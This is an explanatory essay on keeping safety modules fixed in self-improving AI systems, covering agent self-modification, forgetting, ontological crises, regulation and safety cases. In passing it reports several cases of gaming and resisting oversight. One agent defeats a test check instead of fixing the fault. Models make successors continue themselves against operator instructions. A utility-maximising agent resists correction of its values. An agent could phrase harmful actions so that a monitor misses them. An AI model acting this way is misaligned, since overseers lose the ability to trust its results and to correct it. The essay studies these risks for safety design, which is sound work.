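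The best agent solved 50.0 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, compared with 20.0 per cent for the original. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents improved by changing their own code, not the model's weights. They added better tools for viewing and editing files, and began making several attempts and picking the best. When the team replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5 per cent on that benchmark, compared with 19.0 per cent for the original agent.

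In a separate experiment, one version of the agent got a perfect score by defeating a check on its output instead of fixing the fault the check looked for. A fixed test has the same weakness here as the frozen reader in the driverless car, because the part being tested supplies the test's input. The team briefly proposes exploring, as a safety measure, an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it.

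*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) describes such systems as a pair, frozen weights W and changeable code C. It accepts that W plausibly sets a ceiling on what the system can do, but argues that a new tool or a better way of dividing up a problem can allow solutions that the earlier configuration could never have proposed, so progress may come in jumps. It warns against taking frozen weights as evidence that a system will develop predictably.

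Later designs leave less fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine used a handwritten procedure to tell each agent what to improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure part of the code that the agent can edit. The new system matched its predecessor's gains in coding and also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. The improvement procedures it developed on those two tasks remained useful when the team applied them to grading Olympiad mathematics. The main experiments kept the tests and the rule for selecting parent agents fixed, but the team also tried letting the system change the selection rule. They write that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to modify its evaluation as well.

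*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes agents, including one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that can rewrite all the source code that runs them, from the system prompt to the control of execution. Only the model and a thin interface stay fixed. The interface calls the model, executes its commands and records each run, so it would be a natural place for a static check. A check there could inspect every command, but the purpose of a command is seldom clear from the command itself.

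In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (SEAL), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a language model write training data for changing its own weights. The model read a passage and wrote a "self-edit", in this case a list of statements that follow from the passage. A separate program trained an adapter on the self-edit, then questioned the updated model without showing it the passage. The self-edits that led to the best answers became training examples, which taught the model to write better ones. A 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model answered 33.5 per cent of questions correctly after training on the passage alone, 39.7 per cent after training on self-edits written before it had learned from its best ones, and 47.0 per cent after training on those written afterwards. Training it on material written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3 per cent.

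The model in SEAL writes training data and sometimes settings such as the learning rate, but the researchers' program carries out the update. That program could leave a static module off its list of trainable weights, and the model could not add it back. The rest of the network would still change. When Zweiger and colleagues applied one self-edit after another, the model gradually got worse at questions about earlier passages. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) keeps the same restriction but notes that a self-edit could in principle be arbitrary code; a system with that freedom could add the module back to the list.

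Some limits exist only as text. The task prompt in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) tells the agent not to modify the tests or the software that evaluates it. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes an agent that may rewrite its code, prompts and identity profile under a written constitution. The agent can't delete or demote the constitution's first five principles, several models review each change to its code, and an operator can stop every process at once. These safeguards protect the wording of the principles, but a language model still decides what the principles mean in each case, which is what worries Lin and colleagues.

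| System | What it can change | What stays fixed | Who or what enforces this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Model, tests, selection of parents | The model's provider and the researchers' program |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code and its improvement procedure | The same, in the main experiments | The same |
| Self-evolving harness | All the code that runs the agent | Model and execution interface | The researchers' set-up |
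| SEAL | Weights, through an adapter | Update step and test questions | The researchers' training program |
| Ouroboros | Code, prompts and identity profile | Core principles and emergency stop | Reviewing models and the operator |

None of these systems contains a static module for perception or interpretation. They mostly hold constant a whole model or the machinery for testing it.

### The next model

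A module fixed in one model has no effect on the next unless the builders include it. A new model starts with new weights and often a new architecture. Copying the module's weights isn't enough, because the new model will probably use different codes. An exact copy of the driverless car's old reader could therefore miss people, as the original did after the rotation. The builders would have to fit a reader to the new codes and test it again, or copy the old encoder along with the old reader.

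Training the successor on the old model's answers doesn't solve this either. The successor learns to imitate the answers, and if the module changed only one answer in 10,000, the training data will contain very little evidence of it. The risk of losing the module also accumulates over generations. If each generation's builders have a 95 per cent chance of including a working module, and nobody restores a missing one, the chance that it is still there after ten generations is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent.

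A module can stop working even if nobody changes it. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) reports on a saved verifier, a component that judges whether a robot has succeeded at its task. Of the later attempts that the verifier passed, 91 per cent had failed. The paper recommends retesting fixed safeguards for each generation of a robot that revises how it learns. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also warns that a constraint which holds for one version of a system's generator or evaluator may fail for the next. Developers can also merge several models into one, and *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) notes that safety properties from the different parent models may then interact in the merged model.

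The old model may itself help build the new one. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes several test scenarios in which models had influence over a successor. Some of the models thought of themselves in a way that allowed a successor to count as another self. About half the time, such a model made the successor a continuation of itself, against the operator's instruction. Most of the time, it also trained the successor to think of itself in the same way. The scenarios didn't involve a safety module, and a model may choose differently in a real training project. But they suggest that instructing a model to include a module in its successor may not be enough. A model with this tendency might pass on a module that it regards as part of itself but drop one that it regards as the operator's.

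### Enforcement, approval and motive

One way to keep the module fixed is to enforce this from outside the system. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends that no changeable component should both propose a change and judge it. A separate gate could use hashes or fixed hardware to refuse any proposal that alters the module. This is feasible because the gate only has to check whether the module would change. It is much harder to determine whether a change elsewhere makes the module irrelevant, or whether the change is an improvement at all.

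*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a limit on such gates. If proposals can be any program, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject everything else. The proof uses a proposal whose behaviour depends on the gate's decision. For example, a proposal could perform badly if accepted and well if rejected, so either decision would be a mistake. The limit doesn't apply if there are finitely many proposals and the gate judges them by a bounded test, but then the guarantee covers only the score on that test. A gate can still protect a module reliably if it is allowed to reject some improvements.

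Even a low error rate becomes a problem over many proposals. A gate that wrongly accepts 1 per cent of dangerous changes has only a 37 per cent chance of stopping 100 of them in a row, if its errors are independent. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) therefore sets two conditions,

Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ TPRₙ = ∞,

where δₙ is the probability of accepting a dangerous change at step n and TPRₙ the probability of accepting a good one. If δₙ is 1/(n + 1)², for instance, the chance of never accepting a dangerous change stays above one half for ever. But a gate that tightens this quickly may also turn away most good changes. The paper finds that gates which sort changes by statistical classification accumulate far fewer improvements than gates which verify them.

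People still have considerable leverage over current systems. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) observe in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that most self-improvement loops level off quickly and still need external tests and criteria designed by people. An operator who controls the tests can refuse to advance any version without a working module. This leverage would shrink if systems learned to evaluate themselves reliably.

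Human approval of structural changes could catch what an automatic gate misses. A person might notice that a new feature lets the planner bypass the module, even though the module's own files are unchanged. The Darwin Gödel Machine accepted changes without human approval, but it kept a record of every version, so people could review the changes later and restore an earlier version. Restoring a robot's earlier software would not undo any physical damage the robot had caused. Reviewers can read a change to Python code far more easily than a change to millions of weights. Some systems leave no pause for approval. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a task.

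Requiring approval only for changes to the module and its connections would keep the number of decisions manageable. Someone would still have to define which changes count as structural, a problem regulators also face with software that changes after approval. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* adds that reviewers must be able to tell an authorised change in people's goals from unauthorised drift. Banning all updates to the module would make this easy, but it would also prevent authorised changes.

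Everitt and colleagues doubt that outside barriers will hold against highly intelligent agents, and think it more robust to build agents that don't want to modify themselves in harmful ways. A realistic agent whose utility function includes the module's judgments would protect those judgments without supervision, and would have reason to pass them on to any successor it built. But it would protect mistakes just as firmly. If the module's concept of harm left out poisoning, for example, the agent would have a reason to preserve that omission. If the designers later found that the original utility function was wrong and tried to change it, the agent would resist, because the change would make the future worse by its current standards. It might even turn off its own ability to learn better values.

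## What a fixed module costs and how the trade-off is managed

Lin and colleagues want to limit architectural dynamism, a system's capacity to reshape itself. Their aim is to increase controllability, the extent to which people can predict, check and correct what the system does. People can rely on tests of a fixed structure for longer, but the structure has to handle every new situation with the distinctions it had when its design was fixed. Engineers face a version of this trade-off when they train networks on one task after another.

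### Keeping old skills while learning new ones

A network that trains on task A and then only on task B usually loses much of its ability at A, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This happens because gradient descent changes weights that A depended on. *FIRE* (2026) defines stability as the ability to keep earlier knowledge when new data arrive, and plasticity as the ability to adapt to new tasks. Strong stability can make a model rigid, and too much plasticity can erase its earlier knowledge. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) sorts remedies for forgetting into four families: replaying some old data, adding constraints to the training objective, separating or expanding the network's capacity, and controlling the direction of updates.

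Progressive networks use the third remedy, with strictly static parts. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, trained one network, which they call a column, on a first game and then froze it. For the next game they added a second column with random weights. Each layer of the new column receives the output of its own previous layer and that of the old column's previous layer:

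newᵢ = f(W · newᵢ₋₁ + U · oldᵢ₋₁).

Training can change W and U but nothing in the old column. No connection runs from the new column back to the old one, so the old column computes exactly what it did before.

The team compared this with other ways of reusing a trained network. They scored each method by its total reward over training, averaged across the best 3 of 25 runs. They scaled the scores so that a network trained from scratch gets 100. The table gives the median score for each group of games.

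| What trains on the new game | Variants of Pong | Other Atari games | 3D mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh network | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the output layer of the old network | 7 | 21 | 85 |
| The whole old network | 160 | 110 | 112 |
| A new column beside a frozen random one | 131 | 95 | 108 |
| A new column beside the frozen old one | 169 | 112 | 115 |

Freezing everything except the output layer was worse than training a new network from scratch, and the network failed to learn most of the Pong variants at all. But when the same frozen network had a trainable column beside it, it learned at least as fast as when the whole network could change. How much a static module hinders learning therefore depends heavily on how much trainable capacity surrounds it.

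What the frozen column had been trained on also mattered. When the first game was ordinary Pong and the second was Pong with noise added to the picture, the new column had to relearn some basic vision, probably because the frozen filters had not been trained on noisy images. When the noisy version came first, all of the vision carried over. This is a reason to train a perception module on difficult and varied input before freezing it.

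A practical drawback of progressive networks is that they grow with every task, although Rusu and colleagues found that later columns used only a fraction of their new capacity. Someone also has to specify the task so that the system can choose the right column. A further limitation for safety is that the design preserves an old skill perfectly but doesn't make the system use it, because a new column can ignore the old ones.

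Elastic weight consolidation is a softer method, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. It leaves every weight trainable but ties each one to its old value with a sort of spring. While the network learns task B, it minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²,

where L_B is the error on B, θ*ᵢ is the value of weight i after task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ, an entry of what statisticians call the Fisher information matrix, estimates how strongly performance on A depends on that weight, so it sets the stiffness of the spring.

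Suppose two weights both equal 1 after task A, and task B needs them to add up to 4, with L_B = ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 4)². The first weight matters a lot to A (F₁ = 10) and the second hardly at all (F₂ = 0.1). With λ = 1, training moves the first weight to 1.02 and the second to 2.80. Their sum is 3.82, so the network has nearly learned B, and the weight that A needs has barely changed. If both weights instead have a penalty strength of 5, they both move to 1.29. Their sum is only 2.57, and the important weight has moved further than before.

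Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern on handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled differently for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced the forgetting somewhat but left the network too little freedom to learn the next task. When the penalty depended on each weight's importance to earlier tasks, the network learned many tasks with only a modest rise in errors. On sets of ten Atari games, where a score of 10 meant human level or better on every game, networks with ordinary training never scored above 1. Networks trained with the new method learned several games, with help from a few weights reserved for each game. A replication with the same title by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirms that the method greatly reduces forgetting and makes learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

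Freezing a weight amounts to holding it with an infinitely stiff spring. In the example, freezing the first weight would also give a sum of about 3.82, so complete protection sacrifices almost nothing there. The dilemma appears when the new task needs the protected weight itself to change. If B requires θ₁ to be 3, a spring with a stiffness of 10 lets it reach 1.18, while a frozen weight stays at 1. The spring also gives no firm guarantee, because a large enough error on B can pull the weight any distance. Neither method was proposed as a safety measure, but the comparison is useful for designing one. A designer can have an exact guarantee for a few chosen parts or looser protection across the whole network.

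### Knowledge that survives without a reader

Some apparent forgetting comes from a mismatch between a network's backbone, which computes representations, and its head, which turns them into answers. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models on sequences of 5 to 15 classification tasks, such as recognising what a bank's customer wants. After the last task, they froze the backbone and retrained only the head.

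With plain training on one task after another, this repair raised average accuracy from 11.1 to 74.7 per cent. With L2KD, a method that trains the model to imitate a teacher network, it raised accuracy from 40.7 to 95.6 per cent, close to the 96.4 per cent that the models reached by learning all the tasks together. Most of the information was still in the backbone, but the head could no longer use it. However, the repair let the head adapt before each test, so these figures measure how much knowledge was recoverable, not how well a working system would do.

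These experiments show that an interpretation module can fail even when perception has lost nothing, and that refitting the module may be enough to fix the problem. They don't show how well a permanently frozen head would have done, because the head had also kept training and had become biased towards the latest tasks.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the dilemma exists inside the backbone, without relying on any head. They measured how well the representations separate the classes of each task and computed two scores,

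stability = average of (a_end − a_after) and plasticity = average of (a_after − a_before),

where the three terms are the separation at the end of all training, just after learning the task, and just before it. Across 150 combinations of model and measurement method, the two scores were always negatively correlated, with an average coefficient of −0.74. Part of this is built into the arithmetic, because a_after counts against one score and in favour of the other. But the same formulas gave weak correlations of mixed sign when the team scored the models' answers instead. A backbone that never changes has zero plasticity on this measure by definition.

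Small adapters on a frozen model fell in between. On the banking questions, they changed the old representations about half as much as full fine-tuning did (−1.91 compared with −3.71), but gained less than half as much on new tasks (2.70 compared with 6.06). This trade-off was not visible in the models' answers, because both methods caused severe forgetting at the head.

### Networks that wear out

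Keeping a network fully trainable doesn't guarantee that it will keep learning. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of equally difficult tasks. Each task was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, using 1,200 training pictures and 200 test pictures. The networks got up to 88 per cent right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a simple linear classifier, and some did worse. This differs from forgetting, because each network was always tested on the task it had just been trained on.

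In a second experiment, a larger network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, adding five at a time while still training on the earlier ones. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. After 40 kinds it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower. A simulated ant-like robot that had to adjust its walk whenever the floor's friction changed also got steadily worse at adjusting. Even with constant friction, performance under a standard learning method improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed.

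Many units in these networks had become dormant, meaning that they almost never responded to anything. The remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a few of the least useful units to random values. It scores a unit's usefulness u by a running average,

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights),

and in the object experiment it replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates. A network that used this method throughout its training did not fall behind networks trained from scratch.

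This remedy could endanger a safety function in the trainable part, though the experiments didn't examine that. Suppose one unit responds only to a person lying in the road. After 1,000 updates without such a person, its score would fall to 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent, of its earlier value. The procedure would then rank it among the least useful units in the layer and might reset it. A static module has a clear advantage here because it can keep a detector that the system rarely needs. The rest of the system can still be refreshed, as long as the resets can't reach the module.

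Larger networks keep their ability to learn for longer. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the token vectors. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle. After every cycle, they trained a copy of each model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly it learned.

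Every model eventually began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. The smallest did so after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million weights held out for seven. The point where the decline began roughly followed

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83,

where T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and P the number of weights. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion weights, the formula gives about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. Three smaller models declined even when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so sudden changes of task are not the only cause.

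The effects were small, and several models got better at learning Vietnamese before they got worse. The formula also comes from only eight model sizes, the largest of which is tiny by current standards. Still, the result weakens the simple view that every fixed part reduces adaptability and every trainable part adds to it. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found no single internal change that explained the decline in all their models, so designers can't yet prevent it by monitoring just one.

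### When the world no longer fits the old concepts

Even when the trainable part learns perfectly, the system may discover that the world is not made of the things its static interpretation module was designed to judge. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. Here, an ontology is the set of states or objects in an agent's model of the world. If a programmer defines a goal over one ontology and the agent then adopts another, the goal may no longer be well defined.

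His first example is an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its programmer defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic or clearly defined objects. It now understands the room better, but its goal refers to things that may not appear in its new model.

The second example is small enough to calculate. An agent believes that it stands in a corridor with four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. Its utility function U gives 1 to location 4 and 0 to the others. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. To translate the goal, de Blanc looks for a function φ that maps each new state to the old one it most resembles, and values the new state by

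U_new(s) = U(φ(s)).

A computer search chooses φ and a map in the other direction so that each model can predict as well as possible the other's forecasts of what happens when the agent moves. The agent sees something different at each end of the corridor, which helps the search match the ends. The search maps the new middle location to old location 2 or 3 with a probability of about one half each, and matches the other locations as expected.

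The table compares this translation with a fixed interpreter that still reads the location numbers the old way. The last column applies the same φ to a different goal, which is to stand at old location 3.

| New location | Matching old location | Translated goal: right-hand end | Fixed interpreter | Translated goal: old location 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
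| 3 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 0 | about ½ |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | undefined | 0 |

The fixed interpreter sends the agent to location 4, one step short of the end, and has no score for the place where the agent should be. The interpreter's function hasn't changed, and the new model of the corridor is more accurate than the old one. The failure comes from combining the interpreter with the new model without translating between them.

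The last column shows that a translation can go wrong too. Suppose the programmer chose old location 3 because it had a charging socket. The socket might be at new location 3 or 4, and the structure of the two models doesn't determine which, but φ sends the agent to location 4 regardless. Translating the goal correctly requires knowing why the programmer wanted it, and an interpreter that contains only scores lacks that information.

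Moral and medical concepts can fail in the same way. Suppose designers build a fixed module that counts a person as dead when the heart has stopped. If the system later learns about operations in which surgeons stop the heart while a machine circulates the blood, the module would treat this routine surgery as killing. It would also miss the death of a patient whose brain has stopped working but whose heart still beats with the help of a ventilator. Here the old concept itself gives the wrong answer, which differs from the case in which a new belief makes a rule seem pointless.

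A designer could try to avoid the crisis by fixing the ontology as well. The old goal would then always apply, but the system would have to describe every discovery in its old terms. In the corridor, it might conclude that leaving location 3 sometimes takes two steps. This works only if the old vocabulary is rich enough; otherwise the system will keep making bad predictions. A frozen encoder makes this harder because it may have discarded the distinction the discovery depends on. De Blanc dismisses the option in a sentence, saying that an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful.

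Another option is to define the goal by the agent's raw inputs, which stay the same whatever the agent believes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about what happens in the world, and an input signal is only a stand-in that the agent may learn to manipulate. He also describes his own method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. In practice, this means somebody will sometimes have to replace a static module, and the system shouldn't decide when.

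### What regulators allow to change

Regulators of medical devices and aircraft already decide when a learning system may change after approval. They usually apply their rules to a whole product rather than a module inside it, but they explicitly treat keeping software unchanged as a safety measure.

In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished locked algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input and doesn't change with use, so it is a constant function in the terms used for static modules. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. The manufacturer can still replace a locked algorithm with a new version, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to the FDA.

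In 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to approve some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, a plan describes the intended modifications, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another submission, provided it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

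For example, a plan for software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from two new types of scanner. The manufacturer could release the retrained version only if it still found at least 92 per cent of the strokes in a stored set of test scans. A version that also looked for tumours would fall outside the plan, however well it performed. All the weights may change under such a plan, but the software's purpose, the kind of change allowed and the test stay fixed.

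The European Union's AI Act of 2024 draws a similar line for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. A provider must put such a system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". The definition has the form

substantial = unplanned AND (affects compliance OR changes the intended purpose).

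For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. An unplanned change doesn't count either if it affects neither compliance nor purpose, but the provider has to be able to tell whether it does. Providers assess many high-risk systems themselves, so a new assessment doesn't always mean that an outsider reviews the change.

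Aviation allows the least change after approval. The 2024 edition of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning covers models that finish learning before approval and are then frozen, and excludes models that learn in operation. Retraining an approved model changes the design, so under the general rules for aircraft the manufacturer must classify the change as minor or major. An organisation with EASA's design approval can approve minor changes itself, while major ones normally go to the agency.

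| Rules | What can change without a fresh approval by the authority | What needs one |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Changes within an approved plan, and changes too small to affect safety or effectiveness significantly | Significant changes outside the plan, including a new intended use |
| EU AI Act | Changes planned in the first assessment, and unplanned ones that affect neither compliance nor purpose | Substantial modifications, which need a new assessment, often by the provider |
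| EASA | Minor design changes that an approved organisation signs off; no learning in operation | Major design changes |

The American and European plans suggest that a developer could list a static module among the parts that no planned update may change, so that replacing it would always require a new review. But a plan that specifies only test results would not ensure that the module's outputs keep their meaning. A retrained encoder could pass every test of the whole product while a rarely used safety reader stopped working, as in the driverless car. The plan would have to require a separate test of the reader.

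### Changing the module on a schedule

One compromise is to keep a module static between releases and replace it at set times. Its weights would stay fixed for, say, six months. The developers would then train a new version offline, test it against the old one, and keep the old one in case they need to restore it. Meanings could then change only at a release, so people would know when to look for changes.

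Developers have to compare the old and new modules case by case. Suppose the old module recognises 99 of 100 kinds of injury and misses poisoning, while the new one recognises poisoning but misses burns. Both score 99 per cent, and only a list of the cases on which they disagree would show the difference. Developers also need to compare each new version with both the previous version and the first one. If each release may score half a percentage point lower than the last, ten releases can lose five points without failing a test.

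Kim and colleagues tried a form of scheduled repair, refitting the head once at each checkpoint with stored examples from the tasks so far, about one per class. This raised accuracy by an average of 23.8 percentage points across four combinations of dataset and training method. A frozen reader could likewise stay constant during operation and be refitted to a retrained encoder at each release. The stored examples would then preserve the module's meaning between versions, so whoever chose and labelled them would have considerable influence over that meaning.

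### Boundaries that limit how far a change spreads

Retesting a whole system after every update takes a lot of work because changes spread. If the code used by one part of a network changes, every part that reads that code may need to adjust. *Beyond Monolithic Models* (Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola, 2026) proposes containing such changes with "symbolic seams", explicit checkpoints between the trainable parts of a system. The paper presents these more as good software architecture than as a safety measure, and reports no experiments.

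A seam receives an object of a declared type, checks it against a numbered version of a set of rules, and passes on the result with a record of the check:

(object, rules version v) → (checked object, status, record).

One example is an office assistant that starts tasks such as purchases. When the company introduces a new approval rule, it can change the rules at one seam without retraining the language model. It then retests that seam with stored cases and goes back to the previous version if something breaks. Developers can also replace a trainable part behind a seam. As long as the declared interface stays the same, they need to retest only that part and its neighbours.

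In the driverless car, a seam between the encoder and the reader would need a carefully written contract. A contract that required only two numbers between −1 and 1 would miss the error, because a person's code meets that requirement both before the rotation, (1, 0), and after it, (0.34, 0.94). But Schuler and colleagues also allow contracts about statistical properties, for instance that the reader must fire for at least 99 per cent of a stored set of pictures of people. A retrained encoder that had rotated its codes would fail this check before the car was driven.

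A seam therefore limits the spread of a change only as far as its contract captures what matters. Schuler and colleagues say that seams make the declared interface checkable but don't guarantee all the reasoning that follows. They also accept some loss of performance, because a network trained as a whole can benefit from undeclared dependencies between its parts. They think the real decision is where to put the seams. For a static module, the obvious places are its input and output, where trainable parts can work around it.

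### Arguing that a system cannot change itself

Developers who rely on a static module eventually have to convince others that it is static. They can do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and classified the claims, arguments and evidence in such cases. One type they identify is the goal-limited claim that a system has no persistent goals, can't modify itself and can't start tasks of its own beyond a session. Their example is a system that cannot "alter parameters without explicit human instruction".

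They count this claim as intrinsic, meaning that it rests on properties of the model itself. They call a claim control-based if software around the model enforces the limit. By that distinction, most current claims that a model can't change its weights are control-based. The model in SEAL, for example, couldn't edit the list of trainable weights because the researchers' program kept it. The evidence should therefore concern that program and its permissions, and asking the model what it would do is largely irrelevant.

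In a case for a static interpretation module, the claim might be that only an approved release can change the module. The argument would be that the agent has no write access to the module's storage and that a separate machine checks the module's hash before every start. The evidence would include the access settings, the hash-check log, and a report from testers who gave the agent tools and a strong incentive to change the module. Lee and colleagues say that claims about limited capabilities call for inspection of the mechanism or adversarial testing of this sort.

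Such a case can quickly become outdated. Many applications depend on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice, so their owners can't assume that the tested version is still running. Retraining, new data and new tools can all invalidate earlier evidence. Lee and colleagues argue that developers must keep renewing the case as the system changes, but they found that at most a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring after release. They also describe "marginal" claims that a system is at least as safe as its previous version. A series of these claims can hide the slow decline that scheduled updates risk, unless each new version is compared with the first.

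The claim also has to cover the ways the system actually changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that continuously running agents adapt mostly through retrieved memories, stores of past experience and skill libraries, and rarely through new weights. The stability–plasticity trade-off applies there too. Even if a safety case proved that every parameter is constant, the agent could gradually learn from its own notes to describe harmful actions to the module in harmless terms. To rule that out, developers would need to restrict what the agent can write to its memory or keep the memory out of the module's input, and either would make the agent less useful.
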